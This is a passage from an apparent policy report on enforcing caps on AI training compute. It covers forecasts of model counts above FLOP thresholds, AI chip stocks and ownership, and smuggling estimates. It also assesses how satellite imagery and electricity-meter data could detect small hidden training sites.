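| End of year | Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | Above 10^26, Epoch AI | Above 10^27, Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 (10–80) | 2 (0–5) |
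| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | | 27 (9–56) |
| 2029 | | | 235 (61–528) | |

Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their fairly close agreement for 2026 is not independent confirmation. Both also count a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, and neither tries to predict how developers would respond to regulation. Many developers who would have trained above a cap would presumably train just below it instead, and the enforcer would have to monitor those runs too.

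### How the forecasts have held up

Kumar and Manning's forecast looks about right at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI counted roughly two new models a month above this level during 2024. At that pace, the count would have risen from 33 in June 2025 to 45 by the end of that year, which matches their median, and would reach 69 by the end of 2026. The pace has probably picked up since 2024. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

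The forecasters' medians for 10^26, 24 to 30 models by now, look too high. Public compute figures place only four models above that threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra. The true number is almost certainly higher, because Google and others do not publish their compute. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26, and GPT-5 probably did too, since it took less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's 2025 list puts at 6.4 × 10^25. If two of the three most prolific developers have released much of their recent work below the threshold, a count near the bottom of the forecasters' ranges, 10 or 12, seems more likely.

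The largest runs have also grown more slowly than forecast. If compute had grown 4.6-fold a year, a successor to Grok 3 in early 2026 would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27, took only about twice as much as Grok 3. No model is publicly known to have passed 10^27, and a count of zero is still within Kumar and Manning's interval of zero to five.

A cap of 10^27 would currently stop hardly any companies, while one of 10^26 would stop at least three and probably a few more.

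### How steeply the count rises as the cap falls

Kumar and Manning's way of dividing compute among model sizes has a consequence for lower caps. They find that the share of a year's training compute used by models up to a given size follows a simple rule:

share of compute = (size ÷ size of the largest run)^k

The exponent k has been between 0.9 and 1.1 in recent years. If k is 1, the models in each tenfold range of training compute use ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. Each model also uses ten times as much, so both ranges contain the same number of models. In general, the number of models changes by a factor of 10^(1−k) with each step down to a lower range. If k is 0.9, the number rises by only 26% per step.

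The number in each factor of ten then depends only on how much of the year's training compute the largest run takes:

new models per factor of ten ≈ 2.3 ÷ (largest run's share)

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. If the largest run uses half of all the compute, the formula gives about five models in each factor of ten, and if it uses 5%, the formula gives 46. It gives 15 at about 16%, the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning use. Their forecast for 2028 is close to this. Subtracting the median counts at successive thresholds gives 14 new models between 10^25 and 10^26, 17 between 10^26 and 10^27, and 14 between 10^27 and 10^28.

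If this also held at lower thresholds, lowering a cap would add little to the cost of enforcing and verifying it. Each tenfold cut would add about 15 new models a year, so a cut from 10^26 to 10^23 would add about 45 a year.

The actual number of models rises from 33 above 10^25 FLOP to at least 324 above 10^23, roughly tripling with each tenfold cut in the threshold. About 290 models fell between 10^23 and 10^25, an average of 145 per factor of ten, compared with 31 between 10^25 and 10^26.

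The difference arises partly because Kumar and Manning count only notable models. Models near the frontier are nearly always notable, since their cost alone qualifies them, but small models usually are not. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 met Epoch AI's notability criteria, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate usable for forecasting. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds this far below the frontier.

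The other reason is that 33 and 324 are totals over several years, while the rule describes the models of a single year. The largest runs of 2021 were far below 10^25, so models from that year can add to the count for the lower threshold but not to the count above 10^25. The yearly number is more useful for a training cap, because an enforcer has to approve or forbid new runs and can do little about existing models. Rahman and colleagues counted 42 models above 10^23 published in 2023 and 21 published in 2022.

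Kumar and Manning try to correct for the missing small models by setting k between 0.5 and 0.7. This raises their median forecast for the end of 2028 to 359 models above 10^25 and 113 above 10^26. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 then multiplies the count by 3.2, instead of doubling it as in the original forecast. The higher ratio is close to the threefold rise in Epoch AI's count and is probably the better guide to what a lower cap would involve.

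If the threefold rise continued below 10^23, there would have been about 1,000 models above 10^22 in mid-2025. This estimate extrapolates into the range where the data are worst. Rahman and colleagues could say only that the number of models above 10^22 grew from a handful in 2020 to hundreds by 2024.

On these figures, each tenfold cut in the threshold roughly triples the number of covered models, so a cut from 10^25 to 10^22 operations would multiply that number by about 30. The number of developers may rise more slowly, since one company can make models of many sizes.

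### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A regulator who wants a steady workload can define the threshold relative to the largest existing model. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator looks up the largest model at the start of each quarter. The rules then cover any model trained that quarter that is at least a tenth of that size.

The median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 will fall within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute. The forecast is 6 to 8 models within a factor of about three, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about 30. The intervals are wide. For the factor of ten, the lower bound is 6 or 7 models a year and the upper bound is between 25 and 35.

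The expected number of models near the largest run stays stable largely because Kumar and Manning measure every model against that run and draw the run's share of compute from the same range each year. The historical counts varied more, with 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but they stayed in roughly the same range while training compute grew enormously.

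Relative thresholds suit rules for supervising the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes a similar aim for the EU's threshold, which is a fixed number, though the Commission can adjust it as technology develops. Relative thresholds do not suit a cap, because a cap that rises with the largest training run does not limit that run, and the cap's supporters want it to stay fixed or fall.

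A relative rule would also work badly as the monitored threshold beneath a fixed cap. With GPT-6 Astra near 10^27 FLOP, "within a factor of ten of the largest model to date" covers runs above about 10^26, so under a cap of 10^24 it would cover no legal runs. Negotiators could measure from the cap instead, but the forecast of 14 to 16 models would no longer apply, because it counts models near a frontier that few developers can afford to reach, while dozens could reach 10^24.

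### Official estimates of how many firms a rule would cover

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The range starts at zero because all or nearly all models then in use were trained with less than 10^26 operations. The rule would also have covered owners of clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers or 50,000 with 8-bit numbers.

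The department expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time. This is a small burden for companies of that size, but the estimate covers only quarterly notices and answers to questions, not inspections. The department expected the number of companies to grow and said it would update the thresholds, which might limit the growth.

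The European Commission has written that "a handful of companies" develop models above the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI's count of 12 developers is higher, but the EU's rules apply only to models offered on its market, and some of the Chinese models may not be offered there. The Commission's website now describes the threshold as "currently under review".

The EU also treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose and that its provider has some basic duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives no count of firms at this level, but says 10^23 is typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset, which by the formula above means about 17 trillion tokens. Models with a billion parameters are small by current standards, and judging by Epoch AI's 324 models, the number of providers worldwide is probably in the hundreds or close to it.

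### Models that nobody counts

All these figures cover only announced models. Rahman and colleagues note that a lab may train a large model in secret, and that they don't know how many labs have done so. Some companies, for example in computer security, sell AI products without describing the models inside. Others announce chatbots that may run on their own model or a rented one. Rahman's team searched news in 15 languages besides English, and the Chinese-language searches in particular turned up many large models the team had not known about.

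Experiments probably account for a larger gap. Kumar and Manning assume that 60% to 70% of AI compute goes to uses other than training released models, including research experiments. A cap on training applies to failed experiments as well as released models. An enforcer could therefore have to check several times as many runs as there are models, even at the largest companies.

Counts are less complete at lower thresholds. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Rahman and colleagues searched only for models with at least one billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), the median downloaded open model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while the average was 20 billion because a few models are very large. A model of the median size would have to train on about four trillion tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP. Most models of that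 size therefore probably fall below even the lowest cap considered here, but nobody has counted the ones that exceed it.

### Counting post-trained models

The number of developers depends heavily on whether the count includes those who start from someone else's model. Epoch AI's forecast treats DeepSeek-R1 and the model it was built on, DeepSeek-V3, as one model because post-trained variants are numerous and hard to track. Epoch AI concedes that some variants could be significant in their own right.

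The EU's guidelines have a similar effect. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. At the 10^25 FLOP threshold, that means more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's AI Office assumed no existing modification was that large, so the rule adds no firms at this level.

*Thomson* (2026) describes models that a developer made by further training existing ones. Further training the larger model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 88,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips (about five weeks on 100 chips). Under the one-third rule, this would make the developer a new provider only if the original model had taken less than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Yet the further training alone was 46 times MIRI's monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

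A strict cap makes it harder to avoid deciding whether a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute used to train the original. The downloadable model gpt-oss-120B already took about five times as much compute as MIRI's cap allows. If the original compute counts, anyone who fine-tunes it ends up with a model above the cap, however little they add, so the potential violators include everyone with a copy and a few chips. If only the added compute counts, nearly all of them are no longer potential violators, including some who change a model considerably. MIRI's separate cap for post-training is a compromise, but if that cap is low, the potential violators would still include developers who appear in none of the counts.

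Some changes to existing models use too little compute to reach any cap in this range. Before the Thomson models, their developer altered the values of an existing model in a project called Snowdon. For the smaller version, the main stage took just under three hours on 16 chips, and total compute was 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about an eightieth of 10^22.

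## Inventories of chips, owners and data centers

Anyone with enough chips can train a model without announcing it, so an enforcer also needs to know how many AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Outside researchers have fairly good estimates of the total and rough estimates of the largest owners' holdings, but they can trace only about half of the world's AI computing capacity to specific data centers. Their lists mostly leave out the small holdings that matter under a low cap.

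### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of AI chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. For Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the capacity, the researchers calculate the number of chips from revenue and prices, then check it against the sales totals Nvidia has disclosed. They convert all chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Most estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

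By this method, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were running by then, assuming installation takes three to six months. The other four to eight million were presumably in warehouses, with server makers or in unfinished data centers, so a register of working data centers would miss them.

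The stock is much larger now. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock has grown at the same rate, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or a tenth of all the computing power sold up to the end of 2025.

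The stock of chips at the end of 2025 was enough for 1,000 clusters of 20,000 H100s, each able to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP within 740 days. The same stock could instead form a million clusters of 20 H100s, each able to exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

### Who owns them

The latest breakdown by owner covers the end of 2025.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
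| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies (without smuggled chips) | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owning company. The top three rows add up to that number, so the traced chips belong to seven companies. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies in the top row held only 63% in early 2024. This concentration makes a high cap easier to enforce, because the records of seven companies would cover more than three quarters of the world's capacity. It helps much less with a low cap, because the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents are enough for about 225 clusters that could reach 10^27, but for 225,000 that could reach 10^24.

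Epoch AI's ownership figures are estimates, because nobody followed individual chips. Its *Methodology* starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divided this revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft 21% of Nvidia's total. It then checked whether the shares assigned to Microsoft and Meta fitted their spending on buildings and equipment. For TPUs, it assumed that Google owned them all.

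The resulting errors are large compared with the number of chips an evader needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the untraced 4.5 million, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit looks weak, because the range for Google alone spans 1.4 million. An enforcer with the power to demand invoices and delivery records could produce far more accurate estimates than researchers working from financial reports.

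Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal who is training a model on it. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably more than a million, but both companies rented nearly all of them. Together with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems for social media and many other uses. An enforcer would therefore need customer records from the cloud companies as well as a list of what they own.

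### Which sites they are in

Koopmanschap and Barten put the share of chips in identified facilities at 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same share. It covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Coverage has since tripled. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data-center list estimates that the list included 46% of working AI capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

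Researchers look for data centers in news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. They estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside, then infer the number and type of chips from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The chip numbers are less certain, because researchers often don't know which chips a building contains.

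Epoch AI reports that one recent version of the list has 96 data centers, whose computers can draw 15.1 GW in total. The smallest are below 50 MW, and the average is nearly 160 MW. The largest is xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI now estimates at almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

If these sites hold 46% of the capacity and the remaining chips use about as much power relative to their capacity, roughly 18 GW of AI computing is somewhere else. That would be about 350 more data centers at an average of 50 MW each, or about 3,500 at an average of 5 MW. The interval for coverage is wide, so the missing power could be anywhere from 4 to 35 GW. Epoch AI says it may be missing many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a substantial amount of computing.

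Coverage is also uneven between countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Customs records give a rough check on national totals. Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An enforcer could use such totals to judge whether a country has declared about as many chips as it received, but not to find undeclared chips.

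### Data centers by size

For smaller sites, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a 2023 survey of the data-center industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (a 70% interval) and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A one-year training run needs about 10 MW at 10^26 FLOP and about 0.1 MW at 10^24 FLOP.

| Cap (FLOP) | Power for a one-year run | Data centers of about this size or larger |
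|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 130 MW | probably dozens |
| 10^26 | 13 MW | 335–1,325 |
| 10^25 | 1.3 MW | roughly 3,000 (interpolated) |
| 10^24 | 130 kW | 10,000–30,000 |

The top row comes from Epoch AI's list of 96 sites, and the others come from the 2023 survey. If we take the middle of each range, the number of data centers rises about 26-fold between 10 MW and 0.1 MW, or about fivefold for each tenfold cut in the cap. If we use the ends of the ranges instead, the increase per tenfold cut could be anywhere from just under threefold to more than ninefold. By comparison, the number of known models roughly triples with each tenfold cut.

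The survey is a poor guide to how many sites inspectors would have to visit regularly. It covers all kinds of data centers, many of which presumably run websites and business software and have no AI chips. It also predates most of the AI building boom, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it probably missed many company-owned and Chinese facilities. It is more useful for estimating how many places an enforcer would have to rule out when searching for hidden chips. Epoch AI has a newer list of more than 500 large clusters known to contain AI chips, but a cap of 10^24 could involve far more.

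At a cap of 10^23 FLOP, data centers are no longer the right unit to count, because one eight-chip server in an office or laboratory is enough to reach it. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" row would fill 420,000 such servers, which is an upper limit on the number of sites those owners could add. The true number is lower because newer chips are faster, so fewer of them make up the same total, and because many of the servers are in large clusters.

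### Small owners

Much less is known about who makes up "everyone else". Epoch AI cannot fully break down the ownership of roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power. It thinks smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of it. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 have fewer than 57,000 H100-equivalents each on average. A company of that size is small for the industry but could still reach 10^27 FLOP in under two years.

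Government-backed projects outside the United States brought in another 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main buyers. Smaller cloud companies own many of these projects, so the two groups overlap. This row also includes some large users outside the AI industry, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

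Universities now have a small share of the world's computing power. In Epoch AI's data on large clusters, companies' share rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, which leaves at most a fifth for universities and governments together. But a small share can still be divided among many owners. A cluster of 16 H100s, MIRI's registration threshold, consists of two servers and costs about $800,000, which many universities and start-ups can afford. Clusters of this size are far too small to appear in a list of the world's large ones.

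### Gaming cards and old chips

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Its figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. They leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI says are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. These gaps hardly affect the world total, because most of the capacity is new, but they matter for a low cap.

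Such a count can miss older chips. At the end of 2022, CoreWeave had 17,000 graphics chips, a mix of data-center models and RTX cards, a line that Nvidia also sells to gamers. Epoch AI left them all out because it didn't know the mix and they would be a negligible part of CoreWeave's computing power today. It assumes many have gone out of service. A retired chip is still a problem for an enforcer if someone can buy it second-hand and use it.

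Consumer cards are missing from the count too. An RTX 5090 has about a fifth of an H100's speed, so a million of them would add only about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the stock at the end of 2025. But in a year, those million cards could equip about 2,600 groups to each reach 10^24 FLOP, or 250,000 groups to each reach 10^22. An enforcer would have to trace the cards through ordinary retailers and private sales, where nobody records who owns them.

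### Tracking new chips

An enforcer can count new AI chips much more easily, because all of them pass through a few factories. TSMC makes most of the processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A chip passes through the same factories whether it ends up in a cluster of 100,000 chips or in a single server, so lowering the cap doesn't add factories to inspect or chips to count.

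Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the enforcer track every chip to a declared site, refuse transfers of chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside the agreement unless there is a special reason to allow them, and stop production at any factory whose output it can't track. If tracking still fails, governments can halt the production of new chips, which is feasible because so few factories make them.

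Inspectors could also cross-check the factories' inputs against their output, because the processors and memory that go into packaging should match the finished chips that come out. Epoch AI already estimates how much of each component the leading chip designers use. Inspectors with access to factory records could do the same calculation with recorded quantities.

The number of chips to inventory is large at any cap, because it depends on demand for AI rather than on the cap's level. Nvidia sold about 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation in 2024, and Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in one quarter of 2026. But each chip is expensive and has an identifiable maker.

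In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power, at least by peak speed, so tracking would have to include Chinese factories too. The public data on them are poor, and Epoch AI warns against taking its error ranges for Huawei's chips too literally because it has no revenue model for them. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but it could still, in theory, reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year.

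### Smuggling and the accuracy an inventory needs

Few factories make the chips, but many more companies handle them afterward. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, and most of the chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls seem to have passed through server makers or small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock.

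The researchers estimated this number in two ways. First, they took the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as missing or allegedly diverted. Adjusting for false allegations, failed deliveries and undetected cases raised that figure to about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

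In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Another allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, and the other 50,000 may have gone to China. Comparing deliveries with the chips on site can reveal a large gap, but only after the chips have left.

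Many of the sales were much smaller. One seller in China told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. If the chips were H100s, each of the smaller orders would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 740 days, and the larger one would be enough to reach 10^26 in the same time.

The next table shows how accurate an inventory must be for each cap. It gives the smallest cluster that could break the cap within 740 days, that cluster's share of the stock at the end of 2025, and how many such clusters 660,000 missing H100s would supply.

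| Cap (FLOP) | Smallest cluster (H100s) | Share of world stock | Clusters from 660,000 missing H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 20,000 | 0.1% | 33 |
| 10^26 | 2,000 | 0.01% | 330 |
| 10^25 | 200 | 0.001% | 3,300 |
| 10^24 | 20 | 0.0001% | 33,000 |
| 10^23 | 2 | 0.00001% | 330,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that the work of tracking new chips depends little on the cap, but each tenfold cut in the cap also reduces the loss an enforcer can tolerate tenfold. Even at 10^27, losing 0.1% of the stock could be enough for a violation, and the smugglers took about 30 times that. Export controls are an imperfect comparison, because they did not require anyone to track each chip to its destination, and China would have to declare its smuggled chips if it joined an agreement. But estimates based on revenue and market shares cannot come close to the accuracy in the table. An enforcer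 would need a register of individual chips, with regular checks that each one is still where its owner says it is. The register would have to start from owners' declarations for the tens of millions of chips already sold.

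## Tests of what can be detected from outside, by size of facility

A register based on owners' declarations misses any chips that owners don't declare. An enforcer has to look for those chips from outside, and its chances of finding them depend mostly on how much electricity a site uses and how much heat it gives off. The table shows how much computation sites of different sizes could perform at 40% utilization, in a one-year run and in the longest run worth starting under a halt.

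| H100s at the site | Power with cooling | FLOP in one year, 16-bit | FLOP in 740 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 160 kW | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 26 kW | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^23 |

### What satellite images show

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and much of the equipment that removes it stands outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore judge how visible a site is by its cooling equipment. The chips in a 10,000-chip site give off about 10 MW of heat, and removing it requires large water-cooled chillers or rows of tall cooling towers on the ground. The site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers next to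 such a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract an analyst's attention.

Cooling towers are uneconomic below 5 to 10 MW, so a site with 1,000 chips would normally use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices also have them. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Its cooling units look like ordinary commercial air conditioners, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

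Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations to identify AI data centers in images. But it usually learns of a site from documents before checking images. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them. Its list is good evidence that images can confirm a large site, but weaker evidence that anyone could find one by scanning a whole country.

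Images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and possibly even from other industrial buildings, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Infrared images may help, because a data center that runs around the clock may stay within a narrow temperature range. The satellite company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that it can take thermal images day and night at a resolution of 3.5 meters. At that resolution, a 12-meter container would be three or four pixels long.

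Aircraft can take much sharper pictures, with details down to centimeters, but they need permission to enter the airspace, and their pictures still show only the outside of a building. Seismic and acoustic sensors have to be placed near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest asking suppliers of other data-center equipment for their records, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips.

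### Clymer's image classifier

The estimate that satellites can detect data centers down to about 10 MW relies on a single test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognizing data centers in images, and tested it on sites whose power capacity was known. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that level. The missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

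Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A classifier that recognized half of all small sites would miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the size at which this classifier starts to fail could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the classifier found, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so mistaking just 1% of them for data centers would produce 59,000 false leads in a real search. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test does not establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

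### A flat load on the electricity meter

Electric utilities know how much power each customer uses and, increasingly, when. Parshall asks whether this is enough to find a separately metered site with 16 H100s, MIRI's registration threshold. The site would draw about 26 kW day and night, roughly the same as 20 average American households.

A load of this size is very unlikely to be on a household meter. The transformers that serve American homes are typically rated at 25 to 50 kVA (roughly the same in kilowatts), and one such site would use at least half of that. It would probably also need a second air-conditioning unit running all year.

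Businesses are harder to rule out, because many of them use this much power. Parshall estimates from a federal survey that 943,000 American commercial buildings draw more than 25 kW on average. What sets a training site apart from most of them is how little its use varies, which utilities measure with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that train around the clock have a load factor close to 1. Parshall found that only six of 796 real buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW (0.8%) had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a simulation of the whole American commercial building stock, almost no buildings of that size had a load factor that high.

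In the simulation, about 490,000 American buildings average at least 50 kW. If 0.8% of them had such a flat load, the enforcer would have about 4,000 innocent buildings to check, which seems manageable. The true number may well be higher. Most of the measured buildings belong to universities and public bodies, so the sample probably contains few cold stores, supermarkets or telephone exchanges, which also use power around the clock. The sample also leaves out buildings averaging between 25 and 50 kW, the range that would include a 16-chip site.

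Most of the necessary data already exist. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which can record consumption every 15 minutes or hourly, frequently enough to calculate a load factor.

### Looking from further up the grid

An enforcer without access to customers' meters could try to use the utility's own instruments, which measure the combined load of many customers. To test this, Parshall took recordings from three meters on the Caltech campus and added to them the load of a 16-chip site for one or six hours at random times. A program then searched for the moment the site switched on.

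At the meter of a single large building, the program found at least 98% of the switch-ons, with at most about two or three false alarms a week. At a point on the campus network that carries about five times as much power, it found 18% to 24% of them in two of the three seasons tested, even with a more sensitive setting that caused more false alarms, and none in winter. At the main supply to the campus, which carries over 20 times as much power as the building, it did no better than chance.

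The meters are accurate enough. Two on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. But lifts, laboratories and air conditioners on the same line switch on and off, and they can change the load by as much as the site does. Utilities can remove part of this variation by subtracting the readings of all the customer meters from the reading of the meter upstream, a method called an energy balance. The remainder is mainly losses and power that no customer meter has recorded.

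In the Caltech data, switching on a 16-chip site changed this remainder by five to seven times its usual variation, but that was only slightly larger than the day's biggest ordinary jump. Nobody has tried this test on a real utility line, which may serve more than a thousand customers whose meters report every 15 minutes at best. Parshall says that AI produced the paper's appendices, which contain the Caltech tests and most details of the cases below, so they deserve an independent check.

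### Hidden loads that utilities have found

Utilities have looked for hidden loads of about this size for years, mostly to catch people growing cannabis or mining cryptocurrency. The best-documented case is BC Hydro, British Columbia's public utility, which by its own figures was losing 850 GWh a year to theft by cannabis growers by the early 2010s, about 1.6% of its sales. Parshall estimates from police files that a typical site used 20 to 32 kW for lighting, which would mean 3,000 to 4,800 sites. If ventilation and cooling used as much power as an American study suggests, each site would have used more power in total, and there would have been only 1,200 to 1,700 sites.

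Before it had smart meters, BC Hydro recorded between 430 and 594 electricity thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the sites that were stealing. It then installed the meters, analyzed their data and sent investigators to suspicious addresses. It also set up about 9,000 measuring points on its lines to compare the electricity supplied with the electricity metered. Theft fell by more than 80%.

The energy balance accounts for little of the drop in theft, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro only began adding these devices to its theft detection in October 2014. Most of the early reduction came from the smart meters and analyzing their data. An energy balance would also not detect a training site that pays its bills, because its meter records all the power the site uses.

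Other utilities have flagged much smaller loads. According to court filings, Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 2,800 kWh a month, or 3.8 kW on average. A 16-chip site uses about seven times as much. In Malaysia, the national utility detected 5,133 electricity thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025.

Chelan County in Washington State is probably a closer comparison, because most of its unauthorized cryptocurrency miners were paying for their electricity. The utility watched for sustained jumps in use, among other methods, and had identified 28 unauthorized operations by March 2018. But it had its own reasons to look, because these customers strained its equipment and often paid the wrong rate. In nearly all of Parshall's cases, the customer was either stealing power or running a business on a household account. A utility has no such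 reason to investigate a paying commercial customer with an unusually steady load, so a regulator would have to order the search.

China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021 and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. Researchers at Cambridge found that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell almost to zero by August that year, then rose to 22% in September, which they took as a sign of substantial underground mining. Even a government with full access to the grid can evidently miss a lot of mining, at least in the first months of a ban.

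These records are good evidence that utilities can find many loads of 20 to 40 kW, but not that they can find all of them. BC Hydro could count an 80% reduction as a success, but a single undetected site could make a cap on training fail.

### Telling training from other work

A flat load suggests that a building contains computers, or perhaps freezers, but it doesn't show that anyone is training a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for a more specific sign, a regular rhythm in the data center's power use. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which uses less power. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the power drawn by the whole data center rises and falls with it. Chips that answer users' requests produce a much more irregular pattern.

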